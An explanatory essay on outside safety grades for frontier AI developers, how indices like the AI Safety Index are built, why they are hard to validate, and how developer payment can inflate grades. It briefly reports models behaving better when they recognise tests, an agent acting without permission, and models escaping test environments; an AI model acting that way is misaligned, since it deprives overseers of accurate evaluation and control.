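# Third-party safety grades for AI developers and the conflict of interest when developers pay

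## What a safety grade is and who pays for it

A safety grade is a symbol or score, such as C+, that sums up an outside evaluator's judgement of how well an AI developer manages safety risks. The companies graded are mostly frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, meaning firms whose general-purpose AI systems are at most about a year behind the best. The risks include criminals using a model to plan a cyberattack, theft of the model itself, and a system pursuing something its developers never asked for. In July 2026 Anthropic received a C+, the top grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

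Outside evaluation has recently moved close to official policy in the United States. On 29 September 2026, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), President Trump unveiled a document in which executives of six large AI and chip companies pledged, among other voluntary steps, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) points out that nobody has settled who will pay these evaluators. If the developer chooses and pays the evaluator, the evaluator has a reason to be lenient, because a disappointed developer can hire a different evaluator next year. Credit rating agencies, which charge the companies whose bonds they rate, have had the same incentive for about half a century.

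### Grades, tests, audits and certificates

Evaluators use several overlapping terms for their work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers the most careful definitions. Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they know the trade well but also stand to gain if it grows. The paper defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power used in training. Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. An assessment involves verification, evaluation or both.

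A model test is the narrowest of these activities. The evaluator gives a system questions or scenarios and analyses its responses, looking either for a dangerous capability, such as skill at hacking, or for bad behaviour, such as lying. The result applies to one model in one setting. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make such results informative outside the specific settings of the test. A grade must also judge the company's conduct. Suppose two developers learn from the same test that their models can write working malware. If one delays the release and builds safeguards while the other releases its model the next morning, the first should get a much better grade, even though the test results are identical.

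Brundage and colleagues use "audit" to mean a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. The audit provides assurance that the organisation's information is accurate, that the organisation meets the applicable standards, or both. An audit against a standard therefore requires a written standard. An audit need not rank anyone, and it can end in a list of findings with no overall mark.

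A certificate is the result of a pass-or-fail audit, such as the one for ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a first stage that reviews the documents and design of the company's management system, and a second that checks whether the system operates effectively. The certificate lasts three years, subject to a surveillance audit each year. Every holder has the same certificate, so a customer cannot tell a company that barely passed from one that passed easily. A grade shows that difference, but the grader has to make a judgement call at each boundary between letters.

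A grade alone doesn't show how much confidence the evaluator's conclusion deserves. An evaluator could give a B after reading a developer's website for a week, or after months of staff interviews and access to internal records. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose a separate scale of four assurance levels, ranging from the lowest, where the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, to the highest, where the auditor can rule out material deception by the company. They place the best current practice in AI at the lowest level and consider the top two infeasible for now. A developer can get a high grade at a low assurance level, and a reader who sees only the letter can't tell.

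### What credit raters mean by a rating

Much of the vocabulary for safety grades comes from credit rating. Moody's, one of the three agencies that dominate that business, describes its ratings as "independent, forward-looking opinions on credit risk". Raters also speak of relative credit risk, and both "forward-looking" and "relative" apply to AI safety grades too.

A relative grade ranks borrowers against each other without giving the probability that any of them will default. When SpaceX sold $20 billion of bonds in June 2026, it was rated Baa1 by Moody's, BBB+ by S&P and BBB by Fitch, according to GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI*. An investor can infer that S&P considered SpaceX a somewhat safer borrower than a company it rated BBB. Similarly, if one AI developer gets a C+ and another gets a C, the evaluator judged that the first did better, but both could still be dangerous.

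A forward-looking grade is a forecast of future conduct or harm. A tally of the public promises a developer has kept so far is backward-looking, though it may be useful evidence about the future. Today's AI grades may not be fully forward-looking, since many of them rest on frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they will handle severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers as percentages. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median. The study also found many commitments too vague for a reader to predict what a company would decide, or to determine later whether it had kept its word. Such scores are decent evidence of what companies have put in writing, but much weaker as forecasts of what they will do under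 commercial pressure.

A credit rating is an opinion, so the agency that publishes it guarantees nothing. If a highly rated borrower defaults, the rating does not oblige the agency to repay the bondholders, and one default does not show that the opinion was unreasonable when the agency gave it. Similarly, an evaluator that gives a developer an A for safety does not promise that the developer's next model will be safe.

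### Who can pay

Investors originally paid for credit ratings. John Moody published his ratings of American railroad bonds in 1909, and his company charged subscribers for them. From about 1970, the large agencies began charging issuers, the companies and governments that sell the bonds, and issuers have mostly paid since. The usual explanations are that cheap photocopying let investors read ratings somebody else had bought, and that financial markets had become more complex. Under this issuer-pays model, everyone can read a rating for free, but the agency's fee comes from the party that most wants a high rating.

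The photocopier problem is worse for AI, because a safety grade fits into a headline and anyone can learn it without paying the evaluator. Selling grades to readers therefore looks like a poor business unless the paying readers get something more detailed. Brundage and colleagues report that AI assessment organisations rely on a mixture of philanthropy and payments from developers. Other possible models include payment by insurers or by businesses that build on frontier models, an industry levy, and a pool of money that a regulator administers. They think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, because an insurer loses money when it misjudges a risk. But they find little empirical evidence on any of the alternatives and decline to recommend one.

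Governments already pay for some safety testing. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models before and after release, reports about £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. The same paper puts METR, one of the best-known private evaluators, at roughly 21 to 50 people.

Philanthropic money can be hard to separate from developers' money. In May 2026 the nonprofit Common Sense Media launched the Youth AI Safety Institute, which tests AI products that children and teenagers use. Its starting budget is $20 million a year, and its backers include the Walton Family Foundation, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation (Duffy 2026, *Child safety lab launching ‘independent crash testing’ for AI tools*). Common Sense says that funders will have no say in operations or research. That helps, but funders can usually still decide whether to give again.

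The table lists each possible payer, with an AI example where one exists. AIUC-1, in the first row, is a certification scheme for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as writing and running code with some autonomy.

| Payer | AI example | What the evaluator produces |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | AIUC-1 certification | A certificate and an audit report |
| Philanthropy | Youth AI Safety Institute, alongside money from developers | Consumer guides and safety benchmarks |
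| Government | UK AI Security Institute | Model tests, with some findings public |
| Insurers | None known; a proposal | – |
| Users of the grade | None known; a proposal | – |

### Whether any developer buys a grade

As of October 2026, no evaluator appears to sell a graded safety rating to a frontier developer. A private grade could exist without outsiders knowing, because evaluators usually work under confidential contracts and some developers do not name the evaluators they use. Credit rating offers a precedent, since Moody's lists private and unpublished ratings among its ordinary products.

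Brundage and colleagues name three sources of public grades: SaferAI Ratings, AI Lab Watch and the AI Safety Index. All three grade developers' published safety frameworks and disclose only limited use of non-public information. A grader who works from public documents needs neither a contract nor permission, and these grades appear to be unsolicited, meaning that the developers neither requested nor paid for them. This removes the most direct conflict of interest, but the grader depends on what the developer chooses to publish.

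AIUC-1 is financed more like a credit rating. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025 with more than 50 controls for AI agents. BSI, a certification body that does part of the work, says the assessment combines adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the agent misbehave) with a structured audit. Schellman, the scheme's first accredited auditor, says the process usually takes four to eight weeks and begins with AIUC's own team helping the client find its gaps.

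In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser says the closest precedent is the issuer-pays model for credit ratings, which he says contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The vendor decides which agent to certify and picks the auditor. AIUC writes the framework, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests and issues the certificates, and it also sells the insurance that certification makes available. AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives AIUC a reason to certify carefully, since it would bear the losses on certified agents. This argument is reasonable for losses the policies cover, but weaker for certified agents that AIUC does not insure or for damage far beyond a policy's limits.

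Still, the buyer of an AIUC-1 certification does not get a grade. PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained*, a thin source from a careers site, lists a certificate, a full audit report and a badge, and names the coding assistant Cursor as a holder. The certificate covers a particular agent and does not show how well a frontier developer handles severe risks across the company.

AIQA Global (2026), a newer entrant, announced in April a rating of how well organisations govern their use of AI, on a scale from 0 to 200, drawing on 250 data points. The company compares itself to the credit agencies. "Every major asset class eventually gets a quality rating," its chairman said. The launch announcement leaves out who pays for the rating, which is intended for businesses that use AI rather than the few that build frontier models. Organisations can also take part without revealing their model details or training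 data, which may be harmless for a retailer but would put much of the relevant evidence about a frontier developer out of reach.

OpenAI and Anthropic are also getting credit ratings, which are easy to confuse with safety grades. Forbes Türkiye's *Yapay zeka destekli girişimden OpenAI ve Anthropic’e kredi notu* (2026) reports that AIR Platforms, a start-up, has rated Anthropic as investment grade and OpenAI as below it. A company could pay its debts on time for decades and still be reckless with its models. But credit ratings do show that raters can come under pressure before they issue a rating. GlobalCapital, citing the Financial Times, writes that two banks advising the companies have been lobbying the major agencies for investment-grade ratings.

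When evaluators do get inside access to a developer, they mostly write reports. For instance, METR reviewed Anthropic's own assessment of the risk that its models might commit sabotage, and outside reviewers criticised drafts of OpenAI's risk assessment for an openly released model. As Brundage and colleagues describe these reviews, neither gave the company a letter grade or a score.

Developer-paid safety grades are partly a future problem. Most public grades are unsolicited, and most paid assessments produce a report or certificate rather than a grade. Developers could start paying for public grades fairly soon, since investors and insurers like scores they can compare and, according to a company post that CNBC quotes, OpenAI is finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. The underlying conflict already exists. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation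 Clearinghouse* (2026) complains that safety claims rest entirely on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they select. "Entirely" is too strong, because government institutes and unsolicited graders also evaluate developers. But developers take part in private evaluations voluntarily, and an evaluator that displeases one may lose access to its next model even if the developer never paid it.

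If developers begin to buy grades, does choosing and paying the evaluator push a grade above what the evidence supports, and by how much? Will a B in 2030 mean the same as a B in 2026, after both the models and the evaluators' idea of normal practice have changed? Will a customer or legislator read a B as a place in a ranking, or as a promise that the developer is safe? There is little direct evidence from AI so far on these questions. Most of what researchers know comes from bond ratings and environmental audits, and some of it applies to AI better than the rest.

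## How a grade is made and how it could be tested

Knowing how evaluators arrive at a grade, and what would show it to be wrong, helps in judging whether payment inflates grades. The AI Safety Index is a useful example because the Future of Life Institute publishes the evidence its reviewers saw. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese developers Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai.

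### From evidence to a letter

The Institute's staff begin with 37 indicators, each covering one practice, such as whether independent experts test a company's models before release. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. Staff collected public documents up to 3 June 2026, including companies' safety reports, research papers, benchmark results and news stories. In April they also emailed each company a 35-question survey on matters that companies rarely publish, such as whistleblower protection. Five of the nine companies replied: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai.

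Staff then arranged the evidence in grading sheets with one column per company. In the risk assessment sheet, OpenAI's column describes tests of its GPT-5.5 model, including 15 simulated computer networks that the model tried to break into. It also includes OpenAI's own conclusion that GPT-5.5 fell below its "Critical" level for hacking because the model could not independently build complete working attacks on well-defended real software. DeepSeek's entry in the same row is "Not Mentioned".

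Seven outside experts, among them the computer scientist Stuart Russell, read these sheets and gave each company a letter grade for each domain within their expertise. The Institute set no weights for the indicators inside a domain, so one reviewer could base a grade mostly on outside testing and another mostly on the biology tests. Two reviewers thought OpenAI's risk assessment covered the broadest range of dangers, but OpenAI disclosed that outsiders had finished testing only after broad use inside the company. The reviewers also faulted the whole industry for running no human uplift trials on its flagship models. In such a trial, some participants attempt a dangerous task with the model's help and others without it. OpenAI received a C+ for the domain.

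Staff then convert the letters to numbers on the American grade-point scale, where a C is 2.0, a C+ is 2.3 and a B− is 2.7. They average the reviewers' grades within each domain, then average the six domains. OpenAI scored 2.28 overall and received a C, while Anthropic scored 2.66 and received a C+. The published letters fit a rule of always rounding down, and both companies were within 0.04 of the next letter up.

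### Information lost in the letter

The rounding rule affects the grades. The last column below shows the letter each company would have received if the Institute had rounded to the nearest letter.

| Company | Score | Published grade | Nearest letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D |
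| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D− |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Under the other rule, six of the nine companies would have moved up, and one would have failed instead of three. Neither rule is wrong, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind share a C despite a gap of 0.27, while OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02. The Future of Life Institute also reports the grades inconsistently. Its tables give OpenAI a C, a sentence in its results section gives the same score a C+, and the scale on its web page for the Index has no pluses or minuses. These slips are harmless in a public report card but would matter a good deal if an insurer had tied a premium to the letter.

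If all seven reviewers had graded all six domains, raising three of OpenAI's 42 grades by one notch each would have produced a C+. Each change would have added about 0.007 to the overall score (0.3 divided by seven reviewers and six domains). Reviewers skipped domains outside their expertise, so fewer changes might have been enough. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether the panel nearly agreed about OpenAI or ranged from B to F. Publishing the spread of grades without names would easily solve this.

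Averaging across domains also loses information. Anthropic received a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety. The two domains count equally, so a company can make up for lacking a credible plan to control very advanced AI by publishing more documents. For someone worried mainly about loss of control, the existential safety grades are more useful than the overall grade, and the best of the nine is a D+. The information sharing domain also includes an indicator for whether the company answered the Institute's survey. Rewarding cooperation is reasonable, but answering a survey doesn't make a developer's models safer.

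The Future of Life Institute admits that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It also struggles to distinguish a company with poor practices from one with poor disclosure. For instance, companies rarely reveal how much they invest in protecting their models from theft, so the institute does not grade it, even though it could matter a great deal.

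### Different graders, different orders

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, grades only a company's safety framework. Its staff score this document against 65 weighted criteria, whereas the Index relies on a panel's overall impression of many kinds of evidence. Each criterion has a checklist, and the scorer picks one of seven values from 0% to 100%. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider"). *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* includes quotations and reasoning for all 780 scores, so a company that disputes its result can find the exact sentence at issue.

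This method is easier to check than the Index, but it relies on what the documents say. SaferAI credits a company for promising outside audits even if the company picks incompetent auditors. Its staff acknowledge the problem and give xAI as an example. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on them. A draft of the framework had also set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the thresholds on hacking tests, and the final version left those thresholds out.

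The graders rank Meta and Google DeepMind differently. SaferAI puts Meta slightly ahead, 21% to 20%. Google DeepMind is well ahead in the Index, 2.01 to 1.32, and on AI Lab Watch, a website run by Zach Stein-Perlman, 20% to 5%. SaferAI says its grades differ because it focuses on written commitments, and Meta's framework describes specific threat scenarios while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary". The other two graders also count things like safety research, where Google DeepMind does better.

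That explanation is probably right for the overall scores, but it can't explain everything. For its safety frameworks domain, the Institute used SaferAI's indicators and underlying evidence, yet its reviewers gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−. Timing may explain some of the difference, because companies revised their frameworks after SaferAI had finished scoring, and Meta's lead in SaferAI's scores was only one percentage point. Still, two competent groups with similar evidence and the same indicators ranked the companies differently. SaferAI discloses a small conflict of its own, having helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that it ranked third of twelve.

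The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, has proposed another design. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* sets out seven criteria, broken down into 21 indicators, and graders give each criterion a letter from A (gold standard) to F (substandard). The paper does not apply the rubric, so there are no company results to compare. Its most useful suggestion may be the Delphi study, in which experts grade separately, see each other's reasons, and grade again. This would show whether reviewers disagree because some missed a piece of evidence or because they weigh the same evidence differently. But a panel can agree and still be wrong, so refining the grading process cannot show that the grades correspond to actual danger.

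### What model tests can say about later behaviour

Grading developers on their models' test results may still require judgement, because the people who run the tests are fairly cautious about what those results mean.

A tester who gets a model to write working malware has shown that it can. It's much harder to show that a model cannot do something, because the tester may have run out of time or used the wrong prompts. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine OpenAI's Astra model before release but got four, so it narrowed its assessment. A voluntary standard that several evaluators follow states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, so a clean result after four is weak evidence of safety. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outsiders often get just 10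 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

Tests also become less useful once every leading model scores near the maximum, because they can no longer distinguish between the models or show how much more the models can do. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96% of the problems in one set of hacking challenges, according to the Index's grading sheets, and the newest models get nearly full marks on almost all tests of that type.

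A further problem is that models increasingly recognise tests of behaviour, such as whether they lie or exceed their instructions, and may behave better during them. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where models believe nobody is watching. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies evaluation, adds that results get noisier as testers move from a single model to a system with tools, and then to several interacting AI agents. Developers are moving towards these more complex systems.

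The tests still have some value. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research doubts that results carry over to new settings, but he told NPR there is fairly strong evidence that current AI systems don't game their tasks to reach some very long-term goal. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a nonprofit research group, considers evaluation results among the best evidence of safety the industry has.

The bigger difficulty for a grade is that the developer will soon have a different model. OpenAI's C rests partly on tests of GPT-5.5, and outsiders had already tested Astra before the end of September. A forward-looking grade relies on the assumption that the company will treat its next model about as carefully as its last one, even when the next one is more dangerous and a competitor is a month ahead, and no test of GPT-5.5 could establish that it will.

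### Discrimination and calibration

The only way to test a forward-looking grade is to compare it with what happens later. Grades have good discrimination if developers with worse grades go on to have more failures, and good calibration if the failure rate implied by each grade matches the rate that follows.

Suppose an evaluator expects 1% of A developers, 3% of B developers and 9% of C developers to suffer a serious failure each year, and the actual rates are 2%, 6% and 18%. The evaluator's discrimination is excellent because the order is right and the gaps are large, but its calibration is bad because it predicted only half the actual failure rate for each grade. If a second evaluator gives every developer the same grade and correctly predicts the industry's average failure rate, its calibration is perfect, but its grade is useless for choosing between developers.

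Credit raters can check both, because they have decades of default records. S&P Global Ratings' *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025), which covers 1981 to 2024, measures discrimination with the Gini ratio. The ratio takes a list of rated companies, ordered from worst grade to best, and measures how close to the top the later defaulters are. It is 0% if they are spread through the list as they would be by chance, and 100% if they all come first. S&P's ratings average 82.9% over one year and 69.2% over seven, so they rank borrowers well but become less informative over longer periods. KBRA's *Global Cumulative Default Rate Study* (2026) finds a similar pattern at that smaller agency, where the ten-year default rate for the riskier class of ratings is nearly 18 times the rate for the safer, investment-grade class.

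S&P has over forty years of data and a Gini ratio above 80%, but its letter grades still aren't calibrated to a stable yearly probability of default. On average, 2.93% of the companies it rates B default within a year, but the figure was 13.84% in 1991, 0.25% in 2007 and 10.87% in 2009. An investor who read a B as a 3% chance of default would have greatly overestimated the risk in 2007 and greatly underestimated it in 1991 and 2009. This isn't necessarily a failure on S&P's part, since the company describes its ratings as a view of the rank order of default risk.

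Two details from the same record are relevant to AI grades. First, one year of results can put neighbouring grades in the wrong order by chance. In 1982, companies rated BB defaulted more often than companies rated B, the grade below (4.24% against 3.18%), even though S&P was rating about 1,400 companies. Second, deciding what counts as a default can take judgement. Nearly 60% of the defaults in 2024 were distressed exchanges, in which a struggling borrower persuades its creditors to accept materially less than it originally promised. S&P has to judge which exchanges count as defaults, so it partly defines the outcome its ratings are tested against.

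The Future of Life Institute does not attach failure rates to its letter grades, so their calibration cannot be tested. With enough developers and enough failures, it would be possible in principle to test whether developers with lower grades fail more often.

### Nine companies are too few

How many would be enough? Take two grades, and suppose that developers with the better grade have a serious failure in 2% of years and developers with the worse grade in 6%. A threefold difference in risk is large, and any insurer would want to know about it. The usual standard for a study like this is 80% power at the 5% level. In other words, if the difference is real, the study has an 80% chance of detecting it, and if there is no difference, the study has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting one. The number of developer-years needed in each grade (one developer observed for one year is one developer-year)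 is approximately:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.06 × 0.94) ÷ (0.06 − 0.02)² ≈ 370

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle term reflects how much the two failure rates would vary by chance, and the last term is the square of the difference between them. With 370 developer-years in each grade, the expected number of failures is about 7 in the better grade and 22 in the worse one.

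Comparing two grades would take about 740 developer-years of data in total. The Index covers nine companies, so collecting that much would take more than 80 years, even if the companies were split evenly between the two grades and never changed grade. The nine are actually spread over five letter grades. By comparison, S&P's figures for 2024 imply that it was rating around 6,800 companies at the start of that year.

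Ten years of the Index would give about 45 developer-years in each of the two grades. The expected number of failures would be 0.9 in the better grade and 2.7 in the worse one, and the better grade would have about a one-in-four chance of recording at least as many failures as the worse one. A decade of results could therefore easily make a good evaluator look useless, and could also make a useless one look good.

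This calculation probably understates how much data is needed, because it treats every developer-year as independent. AI developers copy each other's methods, so a flaw in a common safeguard could cause failures at several companies in the same year, just as a recession can make many borrowers default at once. Rarer events also need more data. Distinguishing a failure rate of 0.2% from one of 0.6% takes about 3,900 developer-years per grade. For catastrophes that might happen once or never, there will never be enough cases to compile the equivalent of a default table.

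Even a small record provides some evidence. Suppose that either the grades work, and developers with the better grade fail at 2% and those with the worse grade at 6%, or the grades are noise and everyone fails at 4%. A single failure by a developer with the better grade then halves the odds that the grades work, while a failure by one with the worse grade raises those odds by half. This is enough to adjust one's trust in an evaluator slightly, but not to settle a dispute between two evaluators who rank the same companies differently.

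### Incidents and near misses as outcomes

The test would need less data if it counted something more common than serious failures. If developers with the better grade had a reportable incident in 20% of years and those with the worse grade in 60%, the same formula gives about 20 developer-years per grade, and nine companies would supply that in roughly five years. Near misses, such as a model getting out of its test environment without doing damage, might be even more frequent.

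The Summer 2026 Index already uses incidents as an input to its grades. A new indicator covers publicly reported events in which a company's AI caused serious harm or could have, along with how the company responded. Reviewers cited reports that xAI's Grok had produced sexual images of minors, lawsuits alleging that OpenAI's chatbot contributed to a user's suicide, and an Alibaba agent that acted without permission. Only incidents that occur after a grade can be used to test it, because earlier ones helped determine it.

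It's also unclear how well reported incidents represent all incidents. The Future of Life Institute says that relying on benchmarks and documented incidents probably understates the scope of harm. This could distort the ranking, because there are several reasons to expect harm to be understated more for some companies than for others.

One problem is that outsiders usually don't learn of a near miss inside a developer unless the developer reports it. A careful company that looks for problems and publishes them will have a longer list than a careless one that never checks, so a simple count could make the best developers look like the worst. OpenAI, for example, regularly publishes reports on malicious uses of its systems that it has disrupted. The Index's reviewers faced a similar problem when they graded how companies treat whistleblowers. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had no reported cases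 of retaliation, which some reviewers counted in their favour, while others thought there was little to evaluate. If a grade falls after each disclosed incident, developers also have a new reason not to disclose them.

Incident counts also depend on how much a product is used. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will feature in more lawsuits than one with a few million, even if it is safer per conversation. Credit raters mostly avoid this problem because any company, large or small, either defaults in a given year or doesn't. Incident counts need to be divided by a measure of use, such as hours, which developers seldom publish. Some companies also get more attention from journalists and courts than others, and a lawsuit is only an allegation until a court decides it.

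A more practical test in the short run might be whether developers with better grades break fewer promises. Anyone could check on the day of release whether xAI had published a report with Grok 4, for example, and a framework with dozens of commitments could allow many such checks a year. However, SaferAI found many commitments too vague to check this way, and a company that makes only modest promises could keep them all and still be dangerous.

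If evaluators use incidents, they should define what counts as an incident before issuing the grades, so that nobody can adjust the definition to suit the results. They should also list incidents that outsiders discovered separately from those the developer disclosed. If a developer looks bad only on the list of disclosed incidents, the most likely explanation is that it reports more than its competitors do.

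## How being chosen and paid by the developer raises grades

A developer that chooses and pays its evaluator can end up with an inflated grade in two ways. It can approach several evaluators and publish only the best result, which economists call shopping. The evaluator can also inflate its grade to keep the client, which they call catering. Honest evaluators rule out catering, but a developer can still shop among them.

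### Shopping among honest evaluators

Suppose three evaluators grade the same developer. All three are unbiased, so each one's errors average out to zero over many developers, and the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). If the developer published one of the three grades at random, it would be right on average. If it publishes the highest, the grade is on average too high by

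3 ÷ (2√π) × σ ≈ 0.85σ

where σ is the standard deviation of a single evaluator's error, roughly the size of a typical mistake. Nobody has lied. The developer has just picked the evaluator whose mistake was most in its favour.

The inflation grows with the number of evaluators, though each extra evaluator adds less than the one before. The last column below assumes that one standard deviation equals one notch on the AI Safety Index's scale, such as the 0.3 points between a C and a C+.

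| Evaluators approached | Average inflation (standard deviations) | Average inflation (grade points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 |

A small difference in score can change a grade. With errors of this size, a developer whose true score was 0.02 points short of a C+, as OpenAI's Index score was, would have a 47% chance of getting a C+ or better from one evaluator and a 72% chance of getting it from at least one of two.

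The calculation overstates the inflation if evaluators' errors are correlated, and they probably are, because AI evaluators read many of the same company documents. If the correlation between any two evaluators' errors is r, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − r). With a correlation of 0.5, the highest of three grades is 0.60 standard deviations too high instead of 0.85. If all three evaluators believed the same false claim in a safety report, all three grades would be too high, but shopping for the highest grade wouldn't increase that error.

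Shopping for grades does harm mainly when some developers do it more than others. Suppose two developers are equally safe, but one commissions a single grade while the other commissions three and publishes the best. If the errors in the four grades are independent, each grade is equally likely to be the highest, so the developer that shopped gets the better grade 75% of the time. If every developer approached three evaluators and everyone knew it, all the grades would rise by the same amount on average, and readers could correct for this by subtracting 0.85 standard deviations.

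*Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models this, assuming that raters report truthfully and that some investors don't allow for the ratings they never see. The result depends on both assumptions. Without the naive investors, everyone would discount a rating that the issuer had selected. The model predicts more shopping when raters' information is noisier, and the formula above shows why, since doubling σ doubles the inflation. Inflation should therefore be worst for new and complicated products, where competent raters disagree most.

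Issuers could shop for credit ratings cheaply because they typically paid an agency only if they asked it to publish its rating. An issuer that disliked a proposed rating could decline it and try another agency. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) quotes Brian Clarkson, then the president of Moody's ratings business, acknowledging that "There is a lot of rating shopping that goes on." He added that the market didn't know which agencies had looked at a deal without being hired to rate it.

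### When leniency pays

Bolton and colleagues also modelled catering. In their model, an investment is equally likely to be good, in which case it never defaults, or bad, in which case it sometimes does. The rater gets a private signal, which is usually correct, and then proposes a rating. The issuer buys the rating only if it is favourable, so the rater earns nothing from an unfavourable one. If the rater calls an investment good after seeing a bad signal and the investment defaults, investors find out and ignore the rater from then on.

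A rater that has seen a bad signal therefore does better by inflating the rating when

fee > e × p × R

where e is the probability that the signal is correct, p is the probability that a bad investment defaults, and R is the future income the rater loses if investors catch it. If the signal is right 80% of the time and 10% of bad investments default, the chance of exposure is 8%. Leniency then pays unless the income at risk is more than 12.5 times the fee. This assumes that after a default investors can always tell an honest mistake from a lie, which the economists themselves call "somewhat extreme". If investors could tell only half the time, the income at risk would have to be 25 times the fee.

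The result depends on the assumption that some investors take ratings at face value. Sophisticated investors understand the rater's incentives and ignore an inflated rating, so an issuer selling only to them would have no reason to buy one. When more investors are trusting, a favourable rating is worth more and the rater can charge a higher fee. The model therefore predicts more inflation in booms, when investors check less carefully and bad investments are less likely to default soon.

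Adding a second rater has mixed effects. Each rater can charge less for a favourable report, because a second good rating is worth less than the first, and this reduces the temptation to inflate. But a rater with a competitor probably also has less future income to protect, and the issuer can now shop for favourable ratings. Over a broad range of the model's parameters, investors and issuers together are worse off with two raters than with one, even though two ratings could in principle provide more information.

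The number of clients matters as well. Consider an evaluator with n clients who pay equal fees every year. Being strict with one of them loses that client for good. Being lenient keeps the client but carries a probability q of exposure, after which nobody trusts the evaluator and it loses all n. Leniency pays when one client's fees exceed q times everyone's fees, or

q < 1/n

An evaluator with 50 clients gains from leniency only if the chance of exposure is below 2%, while one with three clients gains whenever the chance is below 33%.

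Late exposure makes this worse, because the evaluator collects fees in the meantime. If exposure would take five years and the evaluator discounts future income at 10% a year, the loss counts for only 62% of what it would if it came today. The threshold for the evaluator with three clients rises from 33% to 54%, so it would gain from leniency even if it were slightly more likely than not to be caught. The analyst who set the grade may also have moved to another job by then.

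Rating agencies had thousands of clients overall, but their mortgage business was much more concentrated. Bolton and colleagues cite a US Securities and Exchange Commission sample of deals backed by subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit), in which 12 arrangers, mostly banks, accounted for 80% of the business. A rater that annoyed one arranger therefore risked losing many future deals.

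Bolton and colleagues treat the value of a reputation as a fixed number. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, instead study a single rater that builds up its reputation and can later exploit it. They find that the fear of losing its reputation keeps the rater honest only if a large enough fraction of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. When complex products become a major source of income, the rater is sometimes too lax, and once its reputation is good enough, it always inflates its grades. A long record of honest grades is therefore less reassuring than it seems, because that record makes an inflated grade valuable.

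An evaluator can cater to a client without consciously lying. A safety grade depends on dozens of judgement calls, and the evaluator can decide the close ones in the client's favour while believing each decision is reasonable. A few such decisions can change the letter grade, and an outsider would struggle to distinguish them from ordinary differences of judgement.

### What happened when issuers began to pay

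S&P switched from charging investors to charging issuers in July 1974, four years after Moody's. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P switched, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Since Moody's was rating the same bonds throughout, a general improvement in companies' finances can't explain the change.

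The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, as if S&P had moved one bond in five up a full category. The higher ratings cut issuers' interest rates by around 0.1 percentage points, which saved $51,000 a year in 1974 money. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds with a larger conflict of interest, which Jiang and colleagues measured by higher expected fees or lower credit quality.

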